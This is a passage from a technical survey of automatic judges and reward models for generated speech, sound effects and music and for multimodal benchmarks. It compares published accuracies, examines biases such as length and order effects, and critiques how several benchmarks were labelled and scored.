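Qwen2.5-Omni-7B learned to produce the notes, explanation and ratings directly from the audio. Once trained, it no longer receives the measurements, so a note about a "very high" pitch is the model's own estimate and may be wrong. The explanations also justify a known answer, a practice that FIRM-Video criticised in video judges. Still, the acoustic detail seems to help, since leaving pitch out of the training examples lowered the correlation with listeners' ratings by more than 0.12.

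| Judge | Dialogues like the training set | Unfamiliar voices |
|---|---|---|
| UTMOSv2 (average over the recording) | −0.19 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with audio | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| Audiobox Aesthetics model, retrained on the same data | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| GSRM | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Half the listeners against the other half | 0.53 | 0.53 |

GSRM outperforms a retrained older model almost only on unfamiliar voices. The team calls 0.53 an upper bound for any judge and says that GSRM approaches it, but the true limit is higher. The 0.53 is the correlation between two halves of the listener panel, whereas GSRM's scores were compared with the whole panel's average, which is less noisy. By the earlier formula for averaging over raters, that average has a reliability of about 0.69, so a perfect judge of the listeners' shared opinion would reach a correlation of √0.69, or 0.83. By the same arithmetic,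 one extra listener would reach between 0.4 and 0.5, so GSRM predicts the panel's average about as well as one more listener would.

The team used GSRM to train an internal speech model on 9,200 spoken prompts. The reward also covered the content of the replies. Five raters then compared each new response with one from the original model. The trained model won on naturalness for 82% of prompts and lost on 12%. On pacing it won 60% and lost 10%, with the rest tied. Because people made these judgements, the gains can't be an artefact of GSRM's own scoring, but nobody outside Meta can repeat the test because the model is internal.

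### Asking whether a sound is there

A generated sound effect has to sound good and match its description. Developers have mostly measured the match with CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP, using the cosine similarity between the text and audio embeddings.

CLAP detects whether a clip is broadly about dogs and cars, but it is poor at telling "a dog barks before a car engine starts" from the reverse. *AQAScore* (Kuan, Chang and Lee, 2026) tested this with matched clips and captions. A model gets credit only if it gets both pairings right, so guessing scores about 25%. The best standard CLAP model scored 21.5% when choosing captions and 9.3% when choosing clips.

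Their alternative adapts a method from image evaluation. It asks an audio-language model whether the clip contains the sounds described in the text, and reads off the probability of each answer before the model writes anything. If s_yes and s_no are the logarithms of the probabilities of "yes" and "no", then

score = e^(s_yes) / (e^(s_yes) + e^(s_no)).

Suppose the log-likelihoods of "yes" and "no" are −0.2 and −1.8. The probabilities are then 0.819 and 0.165, and the score is 0.819 / 0.984 = 0.83. Dividing by the sum excludes the small probability the model gives to other words. The score equals σ(s_yes − s_no), the function in the Bradley-Terry rule, applied here to two answers about one clip.

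With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this method scored 67% on captions and 52% on clips in the test of event order. Its correlation with human ratings on the RELATE set was 0.54, against 0.45 for the best CLAP model. Asking the same Qwen model to write a rating gave a correlation of only 0.44, probably because a written rating has few possible values and so misses small differences that a probability can reflect. Describing the clip in text and then comparing the description with the prompt gave 0.41.

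The advantage over CLAP is smaller on ordinary preference pairs. On pairs from RELATE with clearly different ratings, Kuan and colleagues got 77.6%, compared with 76.0% for the best CLAP model. The method seems most useful for prompts with several events or a required order. It measures only how well the audio matches the text, so a recording with audible hiss can still get a high score if it contains the right sounds.

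In *Resonate*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this score as the reward for a sound generator. They first checked it against human ratings on another set, PAM, where Qwen3-Omni had a correlation of 0.575, compared with 0.472 for CLAP. They then trained the generator with GRPO, using Qwen2.5-Omni as the judge and groups of 24 clips per prompt. They evaluated it with Qwen3-Omni to reduce the risk of rewarding one judge's quirks.

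The generator's average yes/no score rose from 0.65 to 0.74. Ten audio experts also rated ten clips from each system. Their average rating rose from 3.44 to 3.86 for overall quality and from 3.37 to 3.83 for relevance to the text. The listening test is small, but it supports the automatic result.

The case for this reward over CLAP is weaker. When Li and colleagues trained the same generator with CLAP as the reward, its yes/no score reached 0.71, and its sound quality was almost the same on an automatic measure. The clearest difference is in the yes/no score, which is based on the same question as the winning reward, and the published comparison of the two rewards did not include ratings from listeners.

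### Audiobox Aesthetics

Audiobox Aesthetics, a model that Meta released in 2025, measured sound quality in that comparison. It was trained on human ratings and scores any recording on production quality, production complexity, content enjoyment and content usefulness. It doesn't take the prompt as input, so a pleasant clip can score well even if it is the wrong sound. For example, among the ten systems in Li and colleagues' results, the older generator AudioLDM-2-Large has the highest usefulness score and the second-lowest yes/no score.

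The four scores don't suit every use. On SpeechJudge's test, content enjoyment was higher for the more natural voice in 69.3% of pairs with ordinary reference voices but only 55.2% with expressive ones. For production complexity, the figure was 44.9% overall, which isn't surprising, since a voice can sound natural without sounding complex.

### Music reward models

MusicRL (2024), an early attempt to train a music generator on preferences, remained closed, so other teams couldn't build on its reward model. Most of the open data was released in 2025. The table lists five collections and, for the four that Kim and colleagues used, the accuracy of their reward model, TuneJury, on held-out pairs.

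| Dataset | How people judged the music | Size | TuneJury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Crowdworkers compared clips | 15,600 pairs | 67.4% |
| MusicPrefs | Crowdworkers compared clips | about 2,500 pairs | 71.8% |
| Music Arena | Users of a live site voted | 2,800 votes | 80.0% |
| SongEval | Professional musicians rated songs | 2,399 songs | 90.8% |
| CMI-Pref | 31 annotators compared clips | 4,027 pairs | – |

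TuneJury's overall accuracy is 70.9% on 2,035 pairs. Its accuracy varies between datasets more because of the pairs than because of the model. The Music Arena figure is based on only 20 pairs, and the SongEval pairs have ratings that differ by at least half a point, which excludes the hard cases.

The model uses frozen encoders to turn the prompt and the clip into vectors, which a small head with 2.8 million parameters turns into one score. One encoder is a version of CLAP. The other, MERT, was trained on music alone and, according to *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026), captures pitch, harmony and rhythm that encoders trained to match audio with text tend to miss. Training the head takes minutes on a single graphics card.

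TuneJury's choice between two pieces of music is more reliable when their scores are further apart. Accuracy was about 46% when the scores differed by 0.13 or less, and about 97% when they differed by 2.64 or more, so a developer filtering data can ignore near-ties. TuneJury is less reliable for judging whether music follows its prompt. SongEval provides no prompts, and the people who judged MusicPrefs never saw them. TuneJury may also score all of a new generator's music too high or too low. Kim and colleagues correct this by fitting an adjustment for each generator, which needs about 4% as much data as retraining.

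In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) built CMI-RM, a reward model for music requests that can include lyrics and a reference recording as well as a description. It scores musicality separately from how well the music follows the request. They trained it first on 110,000 pairs labelled by Qwen3-Omni, then on human judgements. TuneJury, which used no machine labels, came within two points of it on outside tests. When CMI-RM was trained on its 6,600 human pairs alone, TuneJury did clearly better, so the machine labels seem to have made up for a shortage of human ones.

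Ma and colleagues' benchmark combines their own pairs with Music Arena and two sets of rated clips. They report that even strong general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro struggle to exceed 80% agreement with people, and call this a significant gap. But when three annotators judged the 500 CMI-Pref test pairs again, they matched the original labels only 75% of the time. If that is how often two people agree, and everyone has the same chance of sharing the majority preference, even a judge that always picks the majority preference would match only about 85% of the labels, so a score of 80% would be close to the limit.

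### Where listeners disagree

Annotator disagreement limits speech judges too. In SpeechJudge's data, annotators agreed fully on 51.5% of pairs and nearly agreed on another 17.2%. On the remaining pairs, almost a third of the total, they had opposing opinions or none in common. They disagreed more about expressive speech than about ordinary speech. Most of the stronger judges also do worse on expressive speech, but disagreement can't fully explain that, because Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73.5% on ordinary voices to 66.2% on expressive ones in a test that contained only unanimous pairs.

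Combining several listeners' opinions gives an automatic judge a more stable standard to match. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for acted dialogue, compared a judge with human annotators on six qualities, giving half credit when only the judge or only the human called a tie. The judge agreed with individual annotators 65% to 73% of the time and with their most common label 66% to 82% of the time. Part of the increase may come from dropping cases where no two annotators agreed, which are probably the hardest.

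SpeechJudge's annotators worked in China, and those who rated English had learned it as a second language. They agreed with each other less on English than on Chinese. A developer who uses SpeechJudge to tune an English voice is therefore optimising for what proficient Chinese speakers of English find natural, and native speakers may notice a misplaced stress that the annotators did not penalise. Adding more annotators with the same background would not fix this.

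## Judging spoken replies

People judge a spoken reply by both its words and its delivery, meaning its tone, emotion, pace and emphasis. The judging instructions in *AudioJudge* give the example of a user who asks a voice assistant to tell a story in an excited voice, and the assistant says "I am speaking excitedly" in a flat monotone. The reply fails even though its words mention what the user wanted and the recording may be clear. The instructions tell the judge to rank it below a reply that sounds excited.

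A transcript leaves out how a reply was spoken. In this case the transcript is misleading, because the flat reply's words express excitement, while a lively reply's words might only tell the story.

*Hearing Between the Lines* (Chandra, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes how two real assistants responded when a user asked for the alphabet in the deep voice of a film-trailer narrator. One recited it in a deep, authoritative voice. The other used a robotic voice and read out a description of a deep dramatic voice along with the letters. The human annotator preferred the first reply, but a judge that read transcripts and a judge that heard the recordings both preferred the second.

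### Three designs

The cheapest design is a transcript judge. A speech recogniser transcribes both replies, then a text model compares the transcripts against the user's request and picks the better reply. Because the text model receives only the words, it can't detect problems with the voice, such as flat delivery.

An audio judge is an audio-language model that receives the recordings themselves, with written instructions on what to compare. It could detect the flat voice if its encoder preserves intonation and the model learned to use that information during training.

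Chandra and colleagues' system, TRACE, describes the voice in text so that a text model can reason about it. It has three steps:

1. Standard software produces a record of each reply. The record has a transcript, scores for emotions such as "happy" and "neutral", similarity to various accents, sound-quality scores, and measurements of pitch, loudness and speaking rate.
2. A text model compares the two records on content, voice quality and delivery. On each, it names the better reply or answers "both good" or "both bad".
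3. A fixed rule combines the three answers into an overall verdict.

For the flat voice, the record might show a high "neutral" score and a pitch that barely moves, next to the words "I am speaking excitedly". A text model can detect that contradiction. The design is a detailed form of modality bridging, and a developer can read the record to see the basis for the verdict. But the record will include any mistake the emotion classifier makes. It also covers only the replies, and the judge receives the user's request as text.

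### How well audio models hear delivery

Before asking for overall preferences, *AudioJudge* tested whether GPT-4o-Audio could detect simpler features of speech. Each task has about 200 pairs of recordings, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Question about two recordings | Plain prompt | Best prompting method on average | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they pronounce the word the same way? | 46.0% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
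| Which one is faster? | 46.9% | 55.3% | 77.8% |
| Is it the same speaker? | 61.5% | 70.0% | 83.0% |

The plain prompt supplies the two clips as separate files. The best method joins them into one recording and joins four solved examples into another. Joining the clips helped most with pronunciation, raising accuracy to 66.0% without any examples. With four examples supplied as separate files, accuracy was 46.5%. The researchers suspect that audio models process one continuous recording better than a prompt that alternates between sound and text.

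Speaking rate remained difficult to judge. People often speed up when they are excited, so a judge that can't tell which clip is faster lacks one cue for identifying the flat voice.

The same team built SpeakBench to test judges on whole replies. It has 82 spoken instructions that call for a particular delivery, such as telling a bedtime story in a whisper or speeding up a countdown as it nears zero. Thirteen voice systems answered them, and four annotators made 508 comparisons between the answers.

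Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the thirteen systems much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o-Audio. Using separate prompts for the words, the delivery and the technical quality of the speech, then taking a majority vote, raised the correlations to 0.91 for Gemini and 0.80 for GPT-4o-Audio.

Those figures are weak evidence of how well a judge handles a single pair. When Chandra and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash as an audio judge on individual SpeakBench pairs, it matched the original labels only 51.4% of the time, compared with 33% for random answers. The two results are compatible because errors on single pairs partly cancel over many comparisons, and because the systems were easy to tell apart, with human win rates from 12% to 80%.

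The judge may also undervalue delivery. In its verdicts, a system combining a speech recogniser, the text model Llama 3 and a speech synthesiser won 43% of comparisons with GPT-4o-Audio. In human comparisons against all opponents, that system won 56% of the time and GPT-4o-Audio won 80%. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, those rates would give the combined system only about a 24% chance of beating GPT-4o-Audio. *AudioJudge* treats the close result as a sign that models that work directly in speech have less of an advantage in delivery than expected, but a judge that misses differences in delivery would produce the same result.

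### Judging the words from sound

Audio judges have much less trouble with content. To test this, *AudioJudge* used a synthesiser to read 7,800 text conversations aloud and compared the judges' choices with the preferences of people who had read the original text. Because ties were allowed, random answers would score 33%.

| Judge's input | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 57.3% | 56.8% |
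| Recordings | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| Transcripts of the recordings | 53.0% | 53.1% |

Listening instead of reading lowered scores by less than two points. The transcripts came from Whisper-base, a small speech recogniser, so a better one would probably close some of the remaining gap. Adding white noise almost as loud as the speech also left most of GPT-4o-Audio's judgements of content unchanged.

When people had called two spoken replies a tie and one was noticeably longer, every judge model tested tended to prefer the longer one. This bias towards length might benefit a reply that describes the speaker's excitement at length but in a flat voice.

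The judge models were also biased by the order of the recordings, more so when judging sound than content. GPT-4o-Audio gave the same verdict in both orders on 89.8% of the content pairs but on fewer than 80% of SpeakBench pairs. When asked which clip was faster, it chose whichever clip came second on 49.2% of pairs, so about half its answers carried no information about speed. On synthetic voices, the bias grew as the two recordings got closer in quality. Developers can detect the bias by running both orders, but they can't use this to determine which reply is better when the verdicts differ.

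### Accuracy and cost of the three designs

Chandra and colleagues compared the designs on new labels because they thought the existing labels gave too much weight to words. On SpeakBench's original labels, a transcript judge had scored 59.8% and the audio judge 51.4%. One annotator relabelled 497 SpeakBench pairs, and another relabelled 314 English pairs from S2S-Arena, a benchmark in which the user's tone often matters. Both annotators judged content, voice quality and delivery before giving an overall verdict, using the same four answers as TRACE.

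The table shows each design's accuracy with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last row is the score for always answering "both bad", calculated from the label counts.

| Judge | SpeakBench, overall | SpeakBench, delivery | S2S-Arena, overall | S2S-Arena, delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 62.7% | 29.8% | 45.9% | 35.4% |
| Audio | 61.1% | 21.4% | 47.5% | 37.7% |
| TRACE | 68.6% | 39.6% | 57.0% | 48.1% |
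| Always "both bad" | 17.1% | 77.1% | 57.6% | 55.1% |

TRACE's overall lead on SpeakBench is good evidence for the design, though the labels come from one annotator. TRACE's verdicts matched that annotator's more often than did those of a second annotator, who agreed with the first on 60% of a small sample.

The result on S2S-Arena is much weaker, since a judge that ignored the recordings and always answered "both bad" would have done slightly better. TRACE's rule for this benchmark gives an overall verdict of "both bad" whenever both replies fail on content or both fail on delivery. Chandra and colleagues justify that rule partly by how often the new labels mark both deliveries as bad, so they partly fitted it to the test. They applied the same rule to the other two judges, which makes the comparison fair, but a developer with different data couldn't count on the same gain.

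TRACE was also worse than the others at picking a winner on S2S-Arena. When the annotator preferred one reply, TRACE agreed 73.5% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the transcript judge and 86.7% for the audio judge. Its advantage came from rejecting pairs of bad replies, where it wrongly named a winner 48.6% of the time, while the other two did so more than 70% of the time. This makes TRACE more useful for testing whether an assistant is good enough than for choosing the better of two replies.

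None of the designs judged delivery well. The annotator found both deliveries unacceptable in 77% of SpeakBench pairs, and the judges were far more lenient. Removing the emotion scores from TRACE's records raised its accuracy on delivery in SpeakBench from 39.6% to 46.2%. Chandra and colleagues warn that results can vary by about three points by chance. This gain is larger, so the emotion classifier may have been misleading the text model.

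The relabelling also left open why transcripts do so well. Even on the new labels, the transcript judge still scored slightly higher than the audio judge on SpeakBench. The old labels may well have been biased towards wording, but the audio judge also seems to have gained little from hearing the replies.

Chandra and colleagues report costs for GPT-4o, which they used to repeat the SpeakBench test.

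| Judge | Accuracy with GPT-4o | Cost for all of SpeakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 60.6% | $2.76 |
| Audio | 53.4% | $12.53 |
| TRACE | 62.1% | $4.16 |

The audio judge cost about three times as much as TRACE because the recordings use many more tokens. TRACE cost 50% more than the transcript judge, for a gain of 1.5 points. With Gemini 2.5 Flash the gain was 5.9 points, so whether the extra measurements are worth the cost depends on the model that uses them.

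### WavReward and SageLM

Training on spoken dialogues is another way to make an audio judge account for delivery. *WavReward* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses training examples with three levels of reply. A reply with unsuitable content scores lowest, one with suitable content in the wrong voice gets a middle score, and one that gets both right scores highest. The reply in the flat voice would get the middle score if its words were acceptable.

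The judge starts as Qwen2.5-Omni. It hears the user and the reply, reasons in writing, and gives a score from 1 to 5. If its score is p and the human experts' score is g, its reward for accuracy is

R = 10 · exp(−(p − g)² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly the reward falls. With σ = 1, an exact match earns 10 points, an error of one earns 6.1 and an error of two earns 1.4. A near miss therefore still earns something, unlike in schemes that reward only the right verdict.

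Ji and colleagues report that training raised the accuracy of their judge, WavReward, from 55.1% to 91.5%. The large gain is striking because WavReward scores one reply at a time, which models that are only prompted do badly. In *AudioJudge*'s tests of speech quality, GPT-4o-Audio scored between 65% and 71% when it compared two recordings and about 50% when it rated each separately. However, Ji and colleagues used their own collection of 30,000 simulated dialogues both to train and to evaluate judges. Some of the mismatches are also easy to hear, such as an angry voice where the user asked for a happy one, though others, such as a flat voice, are subtler.

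In *SageLM*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to compare two spoken replies on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness, following instructions in general, and following instructions about the voice. Their dataset has 324,774 examples. For the examples about content, seven speech synthesisers read aloud text replies from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had already rated. For those about delivery, the team generated some replies in the requested voice and others in a wrong one. The wrong voices for a "happy" request include a neutral one, which is very close to the flat voice.

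SageLM agreed with people 82.8% of the time. The best transcript judge in the comparison, which combined Whisper with GPT-4o, was 7.4 points behind, and the best other speech model was 26.2 points behind. Unlike WavReward, SageLM takes the user's request as text. Ge and colleagues chose this so that assistants trained on different synthetic voices would get the same test. SageLM can therefore check whether a reply sounds happy when the user asks for that in words, but not whether the reply suits a user who sounds exhausted.

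Ge and colleagues also checked whether the judges' explanations matched their scores. They trained one version with GRPO, rewarding only the score, and found that the explanation contradicted the score in 39 of the 100 outputs they read. They therefore trained the final judge to imitate written explanations as well as verdicts.

### SDiaReward's two kinds of pair

Lu and colleagues built SDiaReward to judge multi-turn conversations, using pairs that differ in only one respect. Each "modality" pair contains a real conversation and a synthetic copy with the same words and cloned voices. Each "colloquialness" pair contains a written-style script and a spoken-style version with fillers such as "uh" and "yeah", both read by the same synthesiser with the same settings.

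Lu and colleagues separate the two because they see two different problems. Text-based judges miss tone and emotion, and assistants built around text give replies that sound scripted when spoken. The March 2026 results give another reason for separate scores, since a single score would partly hide a weakness in several general models. These models recognise spoken style almost perfectly, probably from the words alone, but are much worse at telling real voices from synthetic ones.

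| Judge | Real or synthetic, micro | Real or synthetic, macro | Spoken or written style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 51.1% | 50.5% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4% | 54.8% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 70.5% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 58.2% | 56.0% | 97.2% |
| SageLM | 50.8% | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| SpeechJudge | 54.4% | 52.6% | 55.2% |
| SDiaReward, 3 billion parameters | 88.6% | 79.2% | 92.0% |
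| SDiaReward, 7 billion parameters | 96.6% | 94.9% | 97.2% |

The smaller SDiaReward scored 99.4% on the test's 824 modality pairs from YouTube, 82.8% on the 466 from scripted studio dialogue and 55.4% on the 186 from acted dialogue. Its micro average, the accuracy over all pairs, is 88.6%, largely because more than half the pairs come from YouTube. Its macro average, which weights the three sources equally, is only 79.2% because the near-chance score on acted dialogue counts for a third.

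A macro average can be more lenient than a micro average. Lu and colleagues' overall macro score gives half its weight to the 250 colloquialness pairs, on which four of the eight general models they tested score at least 97%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 77.2% on the overall macro average but 61.8% on the micro average.

SageLM and SpeechJudge score close to chance on this test, but neither was built for this task. SageLM compares single synthetic replies, and SpeechJudge compares the naturalness of synthetic voices. SDiaReward's training pairs, by contrast, were made in the same way and with the same synthesiser as the test pairs.

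The modality labels also only loosely reflect what a user wants from a spoken reply. If a real person said "I am speaking excitedly" in a flat voice and the synthetic copy sounded excited, the label would still mark the person's speech as better.

Three annotators judged a random sample of 20 pairs and agreed with these labels 76.7% of the time. The larger SDiaReward matches 96.7% of the labels overall and all of those for the YouTube pairs. Twenty pairs are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that the model partly learned how the pairs were made instead of what listeners prefer.

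Lu and colleagues tested whether SDiaReward had only learned to spot artefacts of speech synthesis. They made new pairs with three other synthesisers and compared SDiaReward with a detector built to recognise fake speech.

| Synthesiser | Fake-speech detector | SDiaReward, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TTS | 89.9% | 98.3% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 38.6% | 95.3% |
| FireRedTTS-2 | 94.5% | 90.9% |

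They conclude that SDiaReward evaluates the delivery of a conversation and not just artefacts. The table supports a weaker conclusion, that SDiaReward generalises to new synthesisers and doesn't use exactly the same cues as this detector. But the detector solved most of the pairs for two of the three synthesisers and beat SDiaReward on one. The detector's failure on CosyVoice 2 doesn't rule out artefacts that a different model could learn to detect. Pairs of human recordings, with one speaker sounding flat and the other excited, would be a better test because neither recording would contain synthesis artefacts.

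SDiaReward's scores can also mislead outside a direct comparison. The typical winning conversation from YouTube scores about +0.8, but the median winner among scripted dialogues scores about −0.24. A developer who kept only conversations with positive scores would discard many scripted ones that were labeled as better.

### Newer tests and missing ones

Most of these percentages come from models that developers have since replaced. *AudioJudge* used previews of GPT-4o-Audio from December 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from April 2025. Even the two comparisons published in early 2026 used general models from 2024 and 2025. Current models may judge delivery better, so the old scores can't show how large the weakness is now.

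*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (August 2026) introduced a more direct test. It gives a judge a user's utterance spoken in one emotional state and two possible replies, only one of which suits that state. If the judge fails, it then hears the utterance in both states and has to match each version to its reply. A judge that fails the first task but passes the second can hear the difference but doesn't use it when it has only one recording. A separate question checks whether the judge recognises the emotion at all. This helps identify what needs fixing, because better hearing won't help a judge that already hears the emotion but doesn't use it.

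In *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), people and an automatic judge compared 416 pairs of replies, and the resulting rankings had correlations of 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. As with SpeakBench, a judge can rank systems almost perfectly and still get many individual pairs wrong. *WavAlign* (2026) uses a stricter test, which takes eight replies to each prompt from the same model and checks whether a judge ranks them as people do. Raters score the content from a transcript and the delivery from the audio.

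Long conversations remain almost untested, so an assistant that gradually becomes irritating over ten minutes would go unnoticed. WavReward's dialogues last between 5 and 35 seconds. SDiaReward's have up to 16 turns but average 40 seconds, and the model cuts or pads each one to 30 seconds.

Interruptions get even less attention. Lu and colleagues keep only dialogues in which the speakers strictly alternate, which excludes cases where the assistant talks over the user or fails to stop when interrupted. They cite a 2026 reward model for turn-taking, so work on this has started.

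Tests of spoken replies are mostly in English or Chinese. *AudioJudge* includes Thai, but only to compare the pronunciation of synthetic voices. Some SpeakBench instructions require the assistant to imitate an accent, but a synthesiser reads every instruction, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a judge handles the range of accents among real users. These studies also don't test whether a judge marks down a good reply because of the speaker's accent. A developer could easily check this with TRACE by changing only the accent scores in a reply's record and seeing whether the verdict changes.

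## Benchmarks that put one judge through several modalities

Most of the tests described so far cover a single modality. SpeechJudge's 77% on natural-sounding voices and Gemini 3 Pro's 74% on generated images come from different judges and different pairs, so we can't use them to tell whether speech or images are harder to judge. Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 allow a closer comparison by testing the same judges on text, pictures, video and sound. Two of them are called Omni-RewardBench, though they come from different teams and test different skills.

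### Nine tasks, one set of judges

Jin and colleagues' Omni-RewardBench has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks. The pairs include 3D objects, which judges receive as pictures from several angles. The three annotators' agreement was 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The table gives average accuracy with ties excluded, so guessing scores 50%. The last column, calculated from the published scores, averages only the six general-purpose models that accept audio.

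| Task | Pairs, including ties | All judges tested on the task | The six that accept audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 417 | 78.4% | 82.3% |
| Answers about images | 528 | 68.6% | 69.2% |
| Answers about video | 443 | 73.8% | 75.8% |
| Answers about audio | 357 | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| Generated images | 509 | 64.6% | 63.6% |
| Edited images | 229 | 58.1% | 61.9% |
| Generated video | 529 | 66.6% | 65.9% |
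| Generated 3D objects | 302 | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Generated audio | 411 | 52.6% | 52.6% |

The text average covers 35 judges and the audio averages cover only six, so the last column is the fairer comparison. There, the drop from text to generated audio is larger, at almost 30 points. But the same six judges score nearly as well on answers about audio as on answers about images. Their audio scores are low mainly for generated clips, where Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 60.9% and Gemini 1.5 Flash only 40.7%, which is worse than guessing.

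Even that result applies to a narrow kind of audio, because Tango, the only generator in the task, dates from 2023. According to the benchmark's statistics, only two models, Qwen-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the answers about audio. A judge could therefore score well by recognising the stronger model's style, much as a predictor given only the generators' names does well on video benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also one of the judges, so it sometimes judged its own answers.

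The number of pairs also overstates how much material there is, because annotators wrote several criteria for the same two responses. They averaged 7.6 criteria per pair of generated images, so the 509 image items probably come from only about 67 pairs. For generated audio, the average was three criteria, which implies about 137 pairs of clips. Scores on these tasks are therefore noisier than you would expect from the counts in the table.

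The criteria seem to affect the verdicts. Jin and colleagues asked models which response they preferred with no criterion, then separated the cases where the criterion favoured the same response from those where it favoured the other. Accuracy was on average 26.3% lower in the second group for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge that ignored the criterion would get everything right in the first group and everything wrong in the second, so these much smaller drops mean that both models usually followed the criterion even when it went against their own preference.

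### The overall score rewards judges that skip audio

Jin and colleagues calculate a judge's overall score by averaging its scores on the tasks it can take. With ties included, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores highest among the general-purpose models at 66.54%, and GPT-4o scores 64.62%. But Claude doesn't accept audio, so its average covers seven tasks, while GPT-4o's covers nine, including generated audio, where it scores 44.5%. On the seven tasks they share, GPT-4o scores higher than Claude, averaging 67.8%.

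With ties excluded, Claude leads on those seven tasks by 76.7% to 76.3%, so the two models are about level. The published ranking also puts Gemma-3 27B ahead of GPT-4o, for the same reason. GPT-4o's audio scores come from a separate model, GPT-4o-Audio-Preview. For choosing a judge from this benchmark, the useful score is the one for the relevant task rather than the overall score.

Older, specialised judges can still score highest in their own area. With ties excluded, HPSv2 has the highest accuracy on generated images (73.7%) and UnifiedReward on generated video (79.8%). HPSv2 has an advantage because some of the images come from HPDv2, which its developers built to train it. Outside their areas, both can do worse than guessing, with HPSv2 at 49.2% on text and UnifiedReward at 46.9% on edited images.

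### Judge Anything

*Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers more combinations of input and output. Its 15 tasks include generating a sound to fit a picture, making a video from a sound, and editing audio. Each task has 100 requests. Four models responded to each request, and the team made two pairs from the responses, for 3,000 pairs in total. Ten annotators supplied the human judgements.

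A majority vote of five judges from the GPT-4o and Gemini families gives the headline accuracies of 66.55% on the five understanding tasks and 53.37% on the ten generation tasks. These figures don't represent a typical judge. Ties count as a third option, so guessing would score about 33%. Without ties, the same vote scores 80.7% and 70.7%, which narrows the gap between understanding and generation from 13 points to 10.

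Pu and colleagues conclude that the output modality matters more than the input modality, with agreement falling from text and images to video and audio. Scores for individual tasks follow this pattern less closely. With a plain prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged about 61% on text outputs, 58% on video, 55% on images and 52% on audio. But within audio it scored 69% on sounds made for a picture and 33% on sounds made for a video, and within video it scored 88.5% on edited clips and 39% on clips made from an image. These differences are much larger than those between the modality averages and may come from the generators, since a task that pairs a good system with a poor one is easy to judge in any modality.

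The wording of the prompt could matter even more. When judges had to work through a checklist for each request before deciding, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 3.1% on edited video and from 52.5% to 10.5% on generated images. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-4o made up details that weren't in the responses and chose one of the three options far too often. The 3.1% score can't be a measure of how well GPT-4o sees video, because it had scored 78.0% on the same pairs.

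Checklists raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on understanding tasks from 60.5% to 70.6%, the largest gain of any judge. But Gemini 1.5 Pro had also drafted the checklists, which people then edited. GPT-4o gained nothing from them on those tasks, and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost about four points.

### Questions that combine sound and vision

Most tasks in the benchmarks above give the judge one kind of media at a time. *Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can combine different kinds. Each of its 1,375 questions comes with an audio recording and either an image or a video, and the judge compares two text answers. One question is which of four pictured instruments is playing in the recording.

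The questions come from four existing benchmarks for omni-modal models. Eight models answered each question. Only two accept both sound and pictures, so the others used modality bridging. For example, a vision-language model received the picture and a written caption of the sound.

A panel of eight models then scored every answer from 1 to 5, with the correct answer in front of them. Some models score generously and others harshly, so Chan and colleagues combined the panel's rankings instead of averaging its scores. They used a Borda count, an old voting method. With eight answers, each panel member's favourite gets 7 points, the next gets 6, and the last gets 0:

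B(answer) = (8 − rank₁) + (8 − rank₂) + … + (8 − rank₈),

where rank₁ is the answer's position in the first model's ranking, and so on. An answer that five models put first and three put third gets 5 × 7 + 3 × 5 = 50 points out of a possible 56. The answer with the most points becomes the chosen response and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected response.

Before picking the two, the team dropped answers whose scores varied too much across the panel. This removes unreliable labels, but it also favours easy pairs, because the models' scores are most likely to match on answers that are clearly good or bad. In the finished benchmark, most chosen answers score 4 to 5 and most rejected ones 1 to 2. The filter also uses the raw scores, so one panel member that gives low scores can get an answer dropped even if it ranked the answers in the same order as the others.

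Graduate researchers in computer science then checked every pair. The team told them not to assume that the highest-scoring answer was the best, and let them correct or discard rankings. The benchmark kept only pairs on which people clearly agreed.

At least four of the eight panel models, including MiniCPM-o-2.6 and InternVL3-78B, were also tested as judges on the benchmark. Qwen-Omni-7B generated answers, helped to label them and was then tested on the labels. This overlap could favour those models slightly, though the correct answers and the human check should limit the effect. It can't explain the top of the ranking, because neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor GPT-4o generated or labelled any answers.

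### How much hearing the test requires

The table shows accuracy averaged over both orders of the two answers. Judges that don't accept audio received captions instead. For the last column, the team removed the sound and the captions.

| Judge | How it received the sound | Accuracy | Accuracy without any sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Recording | 83.8% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | Caption by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 79.3% |
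| GPT-4o | Caption by Qwen2-Audio | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | Caption by Qwen2-Audio | 78.8% | 76.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | Caption by Qwen2-Audio | 75.6% | 62.9% |
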